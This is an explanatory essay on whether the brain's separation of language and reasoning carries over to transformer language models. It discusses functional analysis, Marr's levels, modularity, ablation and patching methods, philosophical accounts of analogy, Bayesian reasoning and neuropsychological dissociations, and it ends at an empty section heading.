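# Structural analogies between cognitive systems and the internal organisation of neural networks

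## The question and the concepts it needs

A structural analogy between cognitive systems is an inference from how one system divides its work internally to how another must divide its own. The first system, whose organisation the arguer takes as known, is the source, and the second is the target. In current debates the source is usually the human brain and the target is usually a large language model. Such a model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can then hold a conversation, write a program or prove a theorem.

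The best-known case concerns language and reasoning. A stroke can take away almost all of a person's language but leave them able to play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Language models both use language and reason, so perhaps they too have separate parts for each. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) gave a careful version of this argument. It separated formal linguistic competence, knowledge of the rules and regularities of a language, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to do things in the world with language, which draws on reasoning, world knowledge and social understanding. The models of the time were close to human level in formal competence but uneven in functional competence. The paper suggested that humanlike language use could require mechanisms that are specialised for formal competence and distinct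 from the rest.

Models have since become much better at reasoning, although the standard architecture has no built-in division between language and reasoning. Either a division developed during training or the models reason without one. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) treated this as an open empirical question and looked for the division inside five models in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*

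### Three claims

"Separate parts" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. Language and arithmetic are a convenient example because researchers have compared the two in both brains and models.

The weakest claim about two abilities, such as writing and arithmetic, is that they are separable, meaning that they can vary independently in behaviour. Some people write well but are poor at arithmetic, and others are the reverse. Observing behaviour is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show whether the two abilities rely on different internal components. A model with perfect grammar and poor multiplication might use the same components for both, and differ in performance only because it trained on far more prose than multiplication.

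A stronger claim is that the system has specialised parts, so that the two abilities depend on different components. Evidence for this has to come from damage to the system or from looking inside it. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, cite patients whose brain damage had severely impaired their grammar but who could still work through arithmetic with nested brackets. To test language models, they extracted a circuit for each of several tasks, meaning a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on that task. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and for calculating the same sum written out in words were similar, but the circuit for spelling out the expression differed from the one for calculating it, even though the input was the same. Across five models, the similarity between circuits depended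 mostly on whether the tasks were linguistic or arithmetic, which is decent evidence for specialised parts of some kind.

The strongest claim is that two systems share the same mechanism, meaning that corresponding components perform the same computation in the same arrangement. Unlike the first two claims, which can be true of a single system, this one always compares two. Suppose a person adds by carrying digits, as taught at school. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), cited by Kisako and colleagues, argue that arithmetic in language models often rests on heuristics rather than a robust general procedure. If so, the person and the model could each have a part specialised for arithmetic, but the two parts would work quite differently. Finding such a part in a model is therefore not evidence that the model calculates as people do.

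### Breaking an ability into simpler ones

Researchers need some idea of what an ability consists of before they can look for the parts behind it. The usual way to get one is functional analysis. The classic account, the philosopher Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), defines analysing an ability as finding a set of sub-abilities whose organised exercise amounts to exercising the ability. "Organised" means that one could write the arrangement as a program or a flow chart. On an assembly line, for example, each station can do one task, and these abilities and the order of the tasks together explain how the line can produce a car.

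An analysis explains more when the sub-abilities are much simpler than the ability and different in kind from it, because most of the explanation then comes from how the sub-abilities are organised. Cummins concluded that the more the program explains, the less the physical details matter, so a person and a machine might plausibly solve a problem in substantially the same way. By contrast, nobody would expect a bell and a synthesiser that make the same sound to make it in the same way. Cummins's argument allows for a shared explanation, but it doesn't establish that a particular person and a particular machine share one.

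The steps in a functional analysis also need not correspond to separate parts of the system, though it is easy to assume they do. For example, the ability to bake a cake from a recipe can be analysed into measuring, stirring and pouring, but the whole cook does the stirring, and the cook need not have a separate part for it. Similarly, a language model might retrieve a fact as one step in a process without having a component dedicated to retrieval.

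The same ability can be analysed in more than one way. For 36 + 47, the school method adds 6 and 7, writes down 3, carries 1, and adds 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. Many people instead round 47 up to 50, get 86, and take away 3. A third method combines an estimate with the final digit. Since 36 lies between 35 and 40 and 47 lies between 45 and 50, the sum lies between 80 and 90, and since 6 + 7 ends in 3, the sum must be 83. The first method requires carrying, the second requires subtraction, and the third requires estimating the sum while also recalling its final digit. A researcher who searched a network for a carrying component and found none would have learned only that the network does not use the school method.

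This limits what anyone can infer from an ability alone. As Cummins put it, "one cannot deduce hearts from circulation", since an artificial pump also circulates blood. We can infer at most that something circulates it. Biologists do infer chlorophyll from photosynthesis, rightly in his view, because chlorophyll is part of the best, and only available, explanation of photosynthesis. Such an inference is weaker when there are more rival explanations, and for addition there are at least three.

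### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) gave cognitive science its standard vocabulary for this problem. Marr's first example was a cash register, which *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (Chirimuuta, 2022) discusses in detail. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds, because a shop needs the total of a customer's purchases. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers, for instance in Arabic or Roman notation, and the steps from the prices to the total. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as cogs, transistors or nerve cells.

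Marr called the levels only "loosely related". Different algorithms can do the same task, and different materials can run the same algorithm, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Findings at one level therefore do not reliably settle what lies at the level below. A claim of separable abilities stays at the computational level, while a claim of the same mechanism is about algorithms. A claim of specialised parts falls somewhere in between, because it specifies which pieces of the implementation serve which task but not the steps they carry out.

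Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, show how easily people confuse one level of description with another. When someone's behaviour fits the rules of logic, the rules may only describe the problem the person is solving, while a different kind of mechanism approximates the solution. The behaviour therefore doesn't establish that the person applies those rules to symbols in the head. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern neural networks show much of the behaviour that researchers once took as a sign of symbolic machinery.

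Chirimuuta argues that we should not take it for granted that natural systems divide neatly into the three levels of task, procedure and hardware. A cash register has these levels because its engineers fix the task first, then a procedure, then the hardware. Chirimuuta's caution also seems fair for language models. People design the architecture and the training objective, but training sets the connection strengths, and no engineer decided which connections should do arithmetic.

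### Faculties, phrenology and modules

People were inferring the mind's parts from its abilities long before neuroscience. Faculty psychology, in its broadest sense, explains mental life by a number of fundamentally different mechanisms, or faculties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who revived this approach, distinguished two kinds of faculty in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Horizontal faculties, such as memory, attention and judgement, work on any subject matter. A vertical faculty handles a single subject, such as music or mathematics, and includes whatever memory and judgement that subject needs.

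Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), the founder of phrenology, believed only in vertical faculties. He reasoned that if there were a single faculty of memory, a person who remembered one sort of thing well would remember every sort well. Since people do not, he concluded that there must be separate memories for music, mathematics and so on, each with its own organ in the brain. Fodor thought this a bad argument, because the same faculty can be strong in one use and weak in another, depending on what else each use draws on. Top chess players remember board positions far better than they remember other material, but the advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged in a way that makes no sense. Their memory for positions comes from understanding chess, so a separate chess memory is not needed to explain it.

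Gall's downfall, though, came from two beliefs about anatomy: that a stronger faculty has a larger organ, and that the skull fits the brain closely enough for the larger organ to show as a bump. Later anatomists mapped the brain from the effects of injury, and their map contradicted the phrenologists'. Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke placed language roughly around the ear, where phrenologists had placed it below the eye. Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018), in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, ran the test the phrenologists never did. Using brain scans of 5,724 people, they compared the curvature of the scalp at about 41,000 points with questionnaire answers and test results that stood in, sometimes jokingly, for Gall's faculties. They had to drop about half the faculties, mostly because too few participants held the relevant jobs. They found no significant effect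 for the rest, and the folding of the brain explained almost none of the shape of the head.

They also remark that Gall's underlying idea, a brain organised around distinct functional modules, was prescient. His hypothesis was reasonable, but he had no sound way of checking it. A second lesson comes from Fodor, who pointed out that a list of abilities is not a list of faculties, so two theorists can agree completely on what a mind can do and still disagree about which faculties it has. For example, people can add 1 and 1, 1 and 2, and so on without end, but presumably one mechanism produces all of these abilities.

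Fodor's own proposal was the module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features that Fodor gave it:

- it deals with a restricted subject matter
- it operates automatically
- the rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps
- it is fast
- it is informationally encapsulated
- its outputs are relatively simple
- it has a fixed neural basis
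- it breaks down in characteristic ways
- it develops on a characteristic schedule

A system counts as modular if it has most of these features "to some interesting extent". Encapsulation matters most. An encapsulated system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. This is why, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines with differently pointing arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them the same length.

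Fodor, the most famous defender of modules, thought that perception and language were modular. He thought that reasoning and forming beliefs were not, since almost anything a person knows may bear on them. "Specialised parts", as defined above, have to meet much weaker conditions than modules do. A group of components would qualify if arithmetic depended on it and grammar did not, even if it was slow, learned from examples and open to information from the rest of the network.

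### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, after "The keys on the cabinet", a head can move the information that the subject is plural forward from "keys", which is needed to continue with "are". A feed-forward block (many papers write MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It contains many hidden units, which are what people mean by "neurons" in a language model. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and produces a number, its activation, which depends on the text. Researchers also use "activation" for the vector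 that a larger component produces.

Each component adds its output to the vector it received. The running total is called the residual stream, and Hanna and colleagues explain that each component's input is the sum of all earlier components' outputs. After the last layer, the network turns the total into a score for every possible next token. This design does not assign different subjects to different parts of the network, so if a transformer has a part for language or for arithmetic, that part formed during training. Smaller specialisations do arise in this way. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that copy material from the input into the output.

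Ablation is the basic tool for finding out what a component does. Researchers switch off or replace the component's activity and see which abilities suffer. If a model can no longer name a country's capital once a certain neuron is set to zero, that neuron seems to have played some role in the recall. But Hanna and colleagues warn that setting activations to zero is risky because they are seldom zero in normal use, so the network may fail merely because it has received an unusual value. Substituting the component's average activation does less harm, though it can still give the network an unnatural value. Activation patching avoids this problem by using the component's activation on another input. For example, researchers can save the activation as the model processes "The key on the cabinet" and insert it while the model processes "The keys on the cabinet". If the next-word prediction shifts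 from "are" towards "is", this suggests that the component carried information about grammatical number.

A loss after ablation shows at best that the component was necessary. To show that a set of components is sufficient, researchers have to ablate everything outside it and check that the behaviour survives, which is how they test a circuit. The absence of a loss is harder to interpret. Cummins gives the example of the left kidney, whose function is to clear waste from the blood even though a person can do without it as long as the right one works. Networks may also contain redundant components, so a component may have a function even if ablating it causes no loss.

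Experimenters cannot ablate parts of a healthy human brain, and much of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow a rise in nerve-cell activity by a few seconds. Each measurement averages over a small cube of tissue containing a great many cells. It shows that a region was active during a task, but not that the task depends on that region.

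## Writing the argument out so that it can be tested

People usually put the comparison between brains and language models in a sentence: the brain keeps language and reasoning apart, so a model that does both well should too. In that form it is hard to tell what would count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives the general shape of such arguments. The source resembles the target in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and so the target has that feature too, or one like it. For language and reasoning, this gives:

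1. People can produce grammatical language and can reason, and so can some language models.
2. In people, the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.
3. So in those language models, the two abilities depend on different components.

The conclusion is that there are specialised parts, not that the mechanism is the same. Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, so the argument's strength depends on how much the premises support the conclusion.

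### Hesse's table

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), set such arguments out as a table with one column for each system. Her simplest example, which Bartha (2015) reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, is for someone wondering whether there are humans on the moon:

| Earth | Moon |
| --- | --- |
| spherical | spherical |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere |
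| humans | ? |

Horizontal relations run across the table and are the similarities and differences between the two systems. Vertical relations run down a column and are the dependencies within one system. In this example, the vertical relations decide whether the argument works. The moon has one similarity to the earth and one difference, but the difference matters more because humans depend on an atmosphere and not on living on a sphere.

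The economist John Maynard Keynes had already supplied names for the rows. In *The Nature of Argument by Analogy*, a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he called the properties that two things share their positive analogy, and the properties that only one of them has their negative analogy. He also distinguished the analogies we know of from the total that complete knowledge would reveal. Hesse's framework adds a third category, the neutral analogy, for features of the source that may or may not hold in the target. The humans in the bottom row belong in this category. An argument from analogy tries to show that an item in the neutral analogy belongs in the positive one.

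### Filling in the table for language and reasoning

Mahowald and colleagues did not draw a table of this kind, but their paper contains the material for one.

| Human brain | Language model | Analogy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produces and understands grammatical language | Does so in English at close to human level | Positive |
| Reasons, knows facts, follows a story, understands other people | Does so too, unevenly in 2024 and much better since | Positive in part |
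| Has no clear spatial division between grammar and meaning within its language areas | Has no clear division between them either | Positive |
| Responds to sentences with characteristic activity in its language areas | Has internal activity from which researchers can predict those responses, even to new sentences | Positive |
| Learns a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million words by the age of ten | Trains on vastly more text | Negative |
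| Uses language together with perception and action | Learns mostly by predicting text | Negative |
| Uses different networks for language and for reasoning | ? | Neutral |

The paper mixes observations of models, inferences from them and advice to engineers, and each needs different support.

The observations are about behaviour. On BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. Functional competence was much patchier. GPT-3 did well at adding two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones. Models could also handle the form of a sentence like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax improves, so does the semantics. Models have since overcome most of these weaknesses.

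Mahowald and colleagues inferred from the behaviour of models that learning to predict the next word is enough for formal competence but apparently not for functional competence. They inferred from the brain that models that master both "would also require or benefit from separate mechanisms". They called this a speculation, but soon afterwards wrote that successful models "will need to be *modular*", and later granted that systems without modules could in principle behave in the same way. A reader could draw any of three conclusions of very different strength from these statements. "Require" and "benefit" also need different tests. A single capable model without separate mechanisms would refute the claim that models require them. The claim that models benefit from them could survive that result, and testing it calls for a comparison of models with and without separate mechanisms.

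The paper recommended separating formal from functional competence and testing each separately. Engineers can build the division in, for instance by connecting a language model to a calculator or a separate memory, which the paper calls architectural modularity. Alternatively, they can train a single network under conditions that encourage it to divide, which the paper calls emergent modularity. A mixture-of-experts design, for example, encourages different sub-networks to carry out different computations.

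This advice could be good even if the inference from the brain is wrong. A model can benefit from a calculator whatever its internal organisation, and testing abilities separately makes sense as long as they are separable in behaviour. The success of a system that engineers built out of modules would not show that an ordinary transformer has modules.

### Which similarities matter

The oldest way to judge an analogy is to count the properties two things share, but there is no settled way to count them. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant, and that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they share another is 0.9. But "a network of units that learns from experience" could be one similarity or three, and the person making the argument chooses which similarities to list.

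A deeper problem with counting similarities is that they may be irrelevant to the conclusion, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. Among swans, the relation "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments, where it means having the same length. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and links A to C if it links A to B and B to C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that line segments of the same length do so too, because these logical properties have nothing to do with why swans flock. Much of the vocabulary used for both brains and language models is no more helpful. Both have "neurons" and "attention", but this gives us no reason to expect either of them to keep language separate from reasoning.

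The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory focuses instead on how well the similarities are connected to one another. When electricity is compared with water, a larger voltage drives a larger current through a wire, just as a larger pressure difference drives a faster flow through a pipe. The two systems share a connected set of relations, even though wires and pipes look different. According to the theory's principle of systematicity, a feature that belongs to such a set is a better candidate for carrying over from one system to the other than an isolated feature.

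Systematicity can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for life on Mars based on the microbes that live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, so present-day Mars matches Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars does. By systematicity, the analogy supports life on Mars today more strongly than life in the distant past. But cold makes life harder, so life was more likely on ancient Mars, even though it is the poorer match. A similarity can count against the conclusion, and we need to know its effect to tell whether it does.

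Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes systematicity as a preference people show when choosing which similarities to use. The resulting inferences are only candidates, which people still have to check against what they know of the target. Understood this way, the theory helps explain why the comparison between brains and language models is so attractive, but it does not show whether the conclusion is true.

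Hesse's own test, her causal condition, concerned the vertical relations. The feature to carry over must be causally connected, in the source, with the properties that the two systems share, and there must be no compelling reason to deny a similar connection in the target. She added that the systems must not differ in anything essential. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as though it were a fluid. A fluid is conserved as it flows, and in Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

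The causal condition rules out the swan argument, but it also rules out some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted laboratory electricity, and Franklin suggested that they might attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods. His suggestion was still good, and he then called for an experiment to test it.

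Bartha keeps Hesse's emphasis on vertical relations but does not require them to be causal. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) states two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection within the source between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target.

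In geometry, for example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. If the sides are x and y, the fixed perimeter makes x + y equal to a constant c, so the area is x(c − x). This is largest when x = c/2, which makes y = c/2 as well. The proof uses a formula for the area, a fixed perimeter and a standard method for finding a maximum. Boxes have a counterpart to each: a formula for the volume, a fixed total edge length and a similar method for two variables. It is therefore plausible that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given total edge length. Boxes differ from rectangles in many other ways, but the proof does not depend on those differences.

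Bartha's procedure is to list the critical factors, meaning the features of the source that are essential to the connection, and then look for them in the target. At least one must be known to have a counterpart there, and none may be known to lack one.

### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he argues that each new condition added to such a test leaves part of the judgement to intuition, so another is needed, and so on without end. He thinks a particular fact that covers both systems, which he calls the fact of analogy, is always what justifies an analogy.

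Galileo, for example, discovered mountains on the moon after seeing points of light through his telescope in the moon's dark part, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and eventually merged with the bright part, as happens on earth when the sun lights the mountain tops before the plains. Norton points out that the inference depends on the moving dark patches being shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, and very little on the resemblance to the earth. Galileo could equally have thought of a head turning towards a lantern in a dark room, where the light catches the tip of the nose first. Anyone who doubts the conclusion would therefore learn more from investigating the shadows than from looking for a better rule of analogy.

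Norton's example from nuclear physics is closer to the case of brains and language models, because the analogy was only partly right. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf, in a standard treatise, listed the similarities and differences much as Hesse would have done, but then compared the model's predictions with measurements instead of weighing one list against the other. The model predicted energy levels poorly but gave a good estimate of the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits. Similarly, a language model might separate grammar from arithmetic as the brain does, but handle social reasoning differently.

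Bartha agrees that analogy has no universal logic and that Norton is right about Galileo, who already knew how shadows work. In many other cases, however, researchers are still hoping to discover the fact of analogy. Some nineteenth-century physicists noticed that hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies and compared it to a tuning fork, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate as tuning forks do, so by Norton's standard they had no warrant for this hypothesis. It turned out to be wrong, but many people reasonably thought it plausible at the time.

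The argument about language and reasoning is in much the same position. The fact that would justify it is roughly that any system that learns both abilities, under conditions that brains and transformers share, ends up separating them. Nobody has established this, and it is much of what people who use the analogy want to find out. On Norton's view, they therefore can't yet draw a conclusion about language models. On Bartha's view, they may have a reason to look inside one, which Norton would also recommend.

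### The worked example under Bartha's conditions

Prior association requires a connection in the human brain between having both abilities and having separate networks for them. Mahowald and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the networks are separate. In brain scans, the language network responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some stroke patients can also still reason after losing almost all language. This evidence does not explain why the networks are separate, and without an explanation we cannot say which features of the brain are the critical factors.

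Suppose the reason is that language and reasoning require such different computations that any learner does better by keeping them separate. Mahowald and colleagues lean towards this view. They hold that the two work best with separate mechanisms, and note that modular structure has emerged by itself in some networks trained on tasks other than language. The critical factors would then be the two tasks and the pressure to do both well. A language model has the same tasks and faces the same pressure, so the argument would meet Bartha's conditions.

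But the reason might be how brains are built. For example, long connections between nerve cells take up space and energy, which could favour placing cells that work together near each other. A standard transformer has no comparable constraint on connecting distant units within a layer. If the separation depended on that constraint, the transformer would lack a critical factor and the argument would fail, however many other similarities there were.

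So the argument passes only if we assume the right explanation for the separation in the brain. That seems to be enough reason to investigate, but not enough to predict the result.

Keynes identified a further risk, which he called a plurality of generators. If a property can come from either of two causes, and only one of them always produces a second property as well, we cannot infer the second property from the first. His example of an unusually strong analogy was the argument for other people's minds. I know that my own conscious states produce some of my actions, so similar actions in other people suggest similar states in them. The only doubt Keynes allowed was that the actions might have a different cause. This is in effect a doubt about multiple realisation, and it is much more serious for language models because they came to use language in a very different way from people.

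### From worth investigating to probably true

"Plausible" can mean that a claim deserves investigation or that it has a good chance of being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these meanings, and Bartha's conditions establish only that a claim deserves investigation. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds as treatments for spasms when one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine was known to do that, so Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might also relieve pain. The curled tails were a good reason to test this conjecture, but they did not show that it was true. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans later showed that meperidine did relieve pain.

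To say how probable a claim is, we need a starting probability and a way to revise it. One proposal that the encyclopedia discusses is that analogies help with the starting point, by showing that a hypothesis deserves a serious prior probability. Bayes's rule then gives the revision. Let O be the claim that a model has a certain organisation, such as separate parts for language and reasoning, and let A be the observation that it has a certain ability. In terms of odds, the rule is:

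P(O given A) / P(not O given A) = [P(O) / P(not O)] × [P(A given O) / P(A given not O)]

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The last is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the ability is with and without the organisation.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of the organisation is 0.2, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the ability has a probability of 0.9 with the organisation and 0.8 without it, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The new odds are about 0.28, so observing the ability raises the probability of the organisation only slightly, from 0.2 to about 0.22.

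Now suppose that the ability has a probability of only 0.1 without the organisation. The likelihood ratio is then 9, the new odds are 2.25, and the probability of the organisation rises to about 0.69.

If 20 of 100 models have the organisation, 18 of those 20 have the ability in both cases. In the first case, 64 of the other 80 also have the ability, so only 18 of the 82 capable models have the organisation. In the second case, only 8 of the other 80 have the ability, so 18 of the 26 capable models have the organisation. A shared ability is therefore weak evidence of a shared organisation unless the ability is rare in models without that organisation. Knowing that 90% of models with the organisation have the ability is not enough, because this is true in both cases.

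The same numbers can be used for a model that lacks the ability. If the ability is rare without the organisation, 2 of the 20 organised models lack it, compared with 72 of the other 80, so a model that lacks it has only about a 3% chance of having the organisation. On that assumption, the uneven reasoning of models in 2024 was evidence that they had no separate parts for reasoning, and their later improvement is evidence that such parts have developed. If reasoning is nearly as easy without separate parts, the improvement is only very weak evidence that they have developed.

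For language and reasoning, nobody has a good estimate of the probability that a model would have the ability without the organisation. Mahowald and colleagues concede that systems without modules could behave in the same way, which implies only that this probability is above zero. Someone whose prior of 0.2 already reflects the fact that models can both write and reason would be counting the same evidence twice if they used that fact to raise it. Evidence from inside a model could have a much larger likelihood ratio. For example, if ablating certain components ruined a model's grammar but left its arithmetic intact, and ablating others did the reverse, that would be hard to explain without specialised parts.

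## Establishing how the human brain divides its work

The argument's second premise, that people use different parts of the brain for language and for reasoning, rests on studies of brain damage and on brain scans. Studies of damage can show that an ability depends on a region, but damage from a stroke is rarely confined to one region. Brain scans can cover the whole brain, although they cannot show that an ability depends on the regions that are active.

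### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, call it a single dissociation when a patient does far better on one task than on another. Suppose that after a stroke someone can do arithmetic but cannot follow grammar. The stroke may have destroyed a part of the brain that handles grammar and missed another that handles arithmetic. But the same part may handle both, with grammar requiring more of it. If grammar requires 80% of that part to be intact and arithmetic only 40%, a stroke that leaves 60% intact will take away grammar and spare arithmetic.

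Now suppose a second patient can follow grammar but cannot do arithmetic. Together the two patients form a double dissociation. This rules out the explanation that both tasks use the same part of the brain and grammar needs more of it, because then anyone who could still follow grammar could also do arithmetic.

Real patients seldom lose an ability completely, so their exact scores matter. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, warns of a pattern that only looks like a double dissociation. These invented scores show it:

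| | Arithmetic | Grammar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | 90% | 70% |
| Patient B | 20% | 40% |

Patient A is better at arithmetic than at grammar, and the reverse is true of patient B. But A outscores B on both tasks, so B may have lost more of the same part of the brain, provided that severe damage affects arithmetic more than grammar. If B had scored 85% on grammar, each patient would have outscored the other on one task, and a difference in the amount of damage could not have explained that.

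Two patients with reading disorders come close to the ideal case. KT read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "mint". WB read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have two routes for reading, one that looks up whole words and one that applies rules of pronunciation. Bullinaria points out that the same scores also fit modules that work one after the other, so the scores suggest some division without showing how it is arranged.

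### Caramazza's assumption

A few patients can tell us about everyone only if all intact human minds share one cognitive architecture, an assumption the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza made explicit in 1986. Without it, a double dissociation proves little, because it combines the losses of two people to show how one mind is organised. Neuropsychologists usually also assume that a damaged mind is the normal one with something missing, rather than a new arrangement formed after the injury.

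There is good evidence that people share a brain architecture at a coarse scale. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, note that virtually every healthy brain has the same broad set of specialised networks. The locations of these networks vary more. Some people process language mainly in the right hemisphere instead of the left, with no apparent disadvantage. Children who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery can still develop close to normal abilities. So Caramazza's assumption seems safe for the claim that language has its own network, but not for claims about where that network lies. The surgery cases also show that a young brain, at least, can reorganise after damage.

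### A double dissociation without separate modules

Even a genuine double dissociation can wrongly suggest that the brain uses separate modules. In deep dyslexia, a severe disorder in which someone may read "forest" as "tree", patients typically find concrete words easier than abstract ones. One patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern. This contrast does not prove that the brain handles concrete and abstract words in separate modules.

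In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut produced both patterns by damaging an artificial neural network that had no such modules. The network worked out a word's meaning from its spelling and its pronunciation from its meaning. It represented each meaning as a set of features, with more features for concrete words than for abstract ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains the result by two sets of connections: feed-forward connections from spelling to meaning, and recurrent connections among the features, which allowed active features to help complete the pattern. The network used both sets for every word, but concrete words, because they had more features, made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words.

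Bullinaria thinks this differs from earlier work with Nick Chater more in terminology than in conclusion. Very small networks aside, that work found only single dissociations in networks that spread every function over all their units. Plaut's two sets of connections did different jobs, so the damage revealed a real division of labour. But it would be a mistake to label the two sets "concrete words" and "abstract words" just because those were the tasks on the test. A double dissociation between language and reasoning could likewise reflect a difference in processing that matters more for one than for the other.

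Double dissociations may also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism. They argue that these were just the two tails of a bell curve, produced by variation in the damage and its effects. Researchers who look through many patients and report the most striking pair also risk mistaking chance variation for evidence of separate mechanisms.

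Chater concluded that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable way to uncover cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged alongside other evidence. This seems right. A double dissociation is more likely if there are specialised parts, but Plaut's network shows that its probability without dedicated modules is well above zero, which makes it weaker evidence for them.

### From an active region to a mental process

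When brain imaging shows activity during a task in a region that earlier studies linked to language, researchers may conclude that the task uses language. This is called reverse inference, and it is risky because it fails if the region also becomes active for other reasons. For example, deduction often activates the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, but researchers can't determine why from the activity alone. *Partially dissociative role of the left inferior frontal gyrus* describes two explanations: deduction may require more syntactic processing, or it may place greater demands on working memory.

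In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack used a database of published imaging results to calculate how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates that a task involves language. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (about 8.5%). Fewer than half of the 365 comparisons in which it was active therefore involved language. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, so activity in the area raises the probability that a task involves language from 0.5 to 0.69, or from 0.2 to 0.36, depending on the starting estimate.

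Localisers reduce this problem by contrasting two sets of stimuli to find the regions that respond more strongly to one of them. Language localisers usually contrast sentences with lists of pronounceable non-words. *The Extended Language Network* (2026) describes one version in which participants see twelve words or non-words, one at a time, for 450 milliseconds each, and then press a button when a drawing of a hand appears, which keeps them alert. After two runs of about six minutes, researchers identify the areas that responded more to the sentences. Both conditions involve looking at letters, so the difference mostly reflects word meanings and sentence structure.

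Researchers can then give the same person an arithmetic task and measure the response in those areas. The localiser does not determine the result, because an area that handled both sentences and arithmetic would also respond more to sentences than to non-words, and would then respond to the arithmetic too. Researchers analyse each person separately because the exact locations differ between people, and averaging many brains can blur neighbouring areas into one.

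The language localiser gives stable results. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* pooled scans of 806 people who had each done one of ten versions of the localiser, some with written and some with spoken language. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) compared six versions of the reading task and found that they identified highly consistent areas within each person. Researchers can also find nearly the same network without a task, by looking for areas whose activity rises and falls together while a person rests.

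Similar contrasts pick out other networks. Han and colleagues distinguish four that matter for language and reasoning:

| Network | Involved in | A contrast that locates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Understanding and producing language | Reading sentences or lists of non-words |
| Multiple demand | Demanding tasks of many kinds, including arithmetic | Remembering the positions of eight squares or four |
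| Theory of mind | Reasoning about what other people think | Reading about false beliefs or false physical representations, such as an outdated map |
| Intuitive physics | Predicting how objects will behave | Judging which way a tower of blocks will fall or what colour its blocks are |

A localiser shows only where activity occurs, so evidence from brain damage is still essential for establishing whether a region is necessary for a task. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language network is active when people make sense of events without words, but that people can do this without it.

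### Reasoning without the language network

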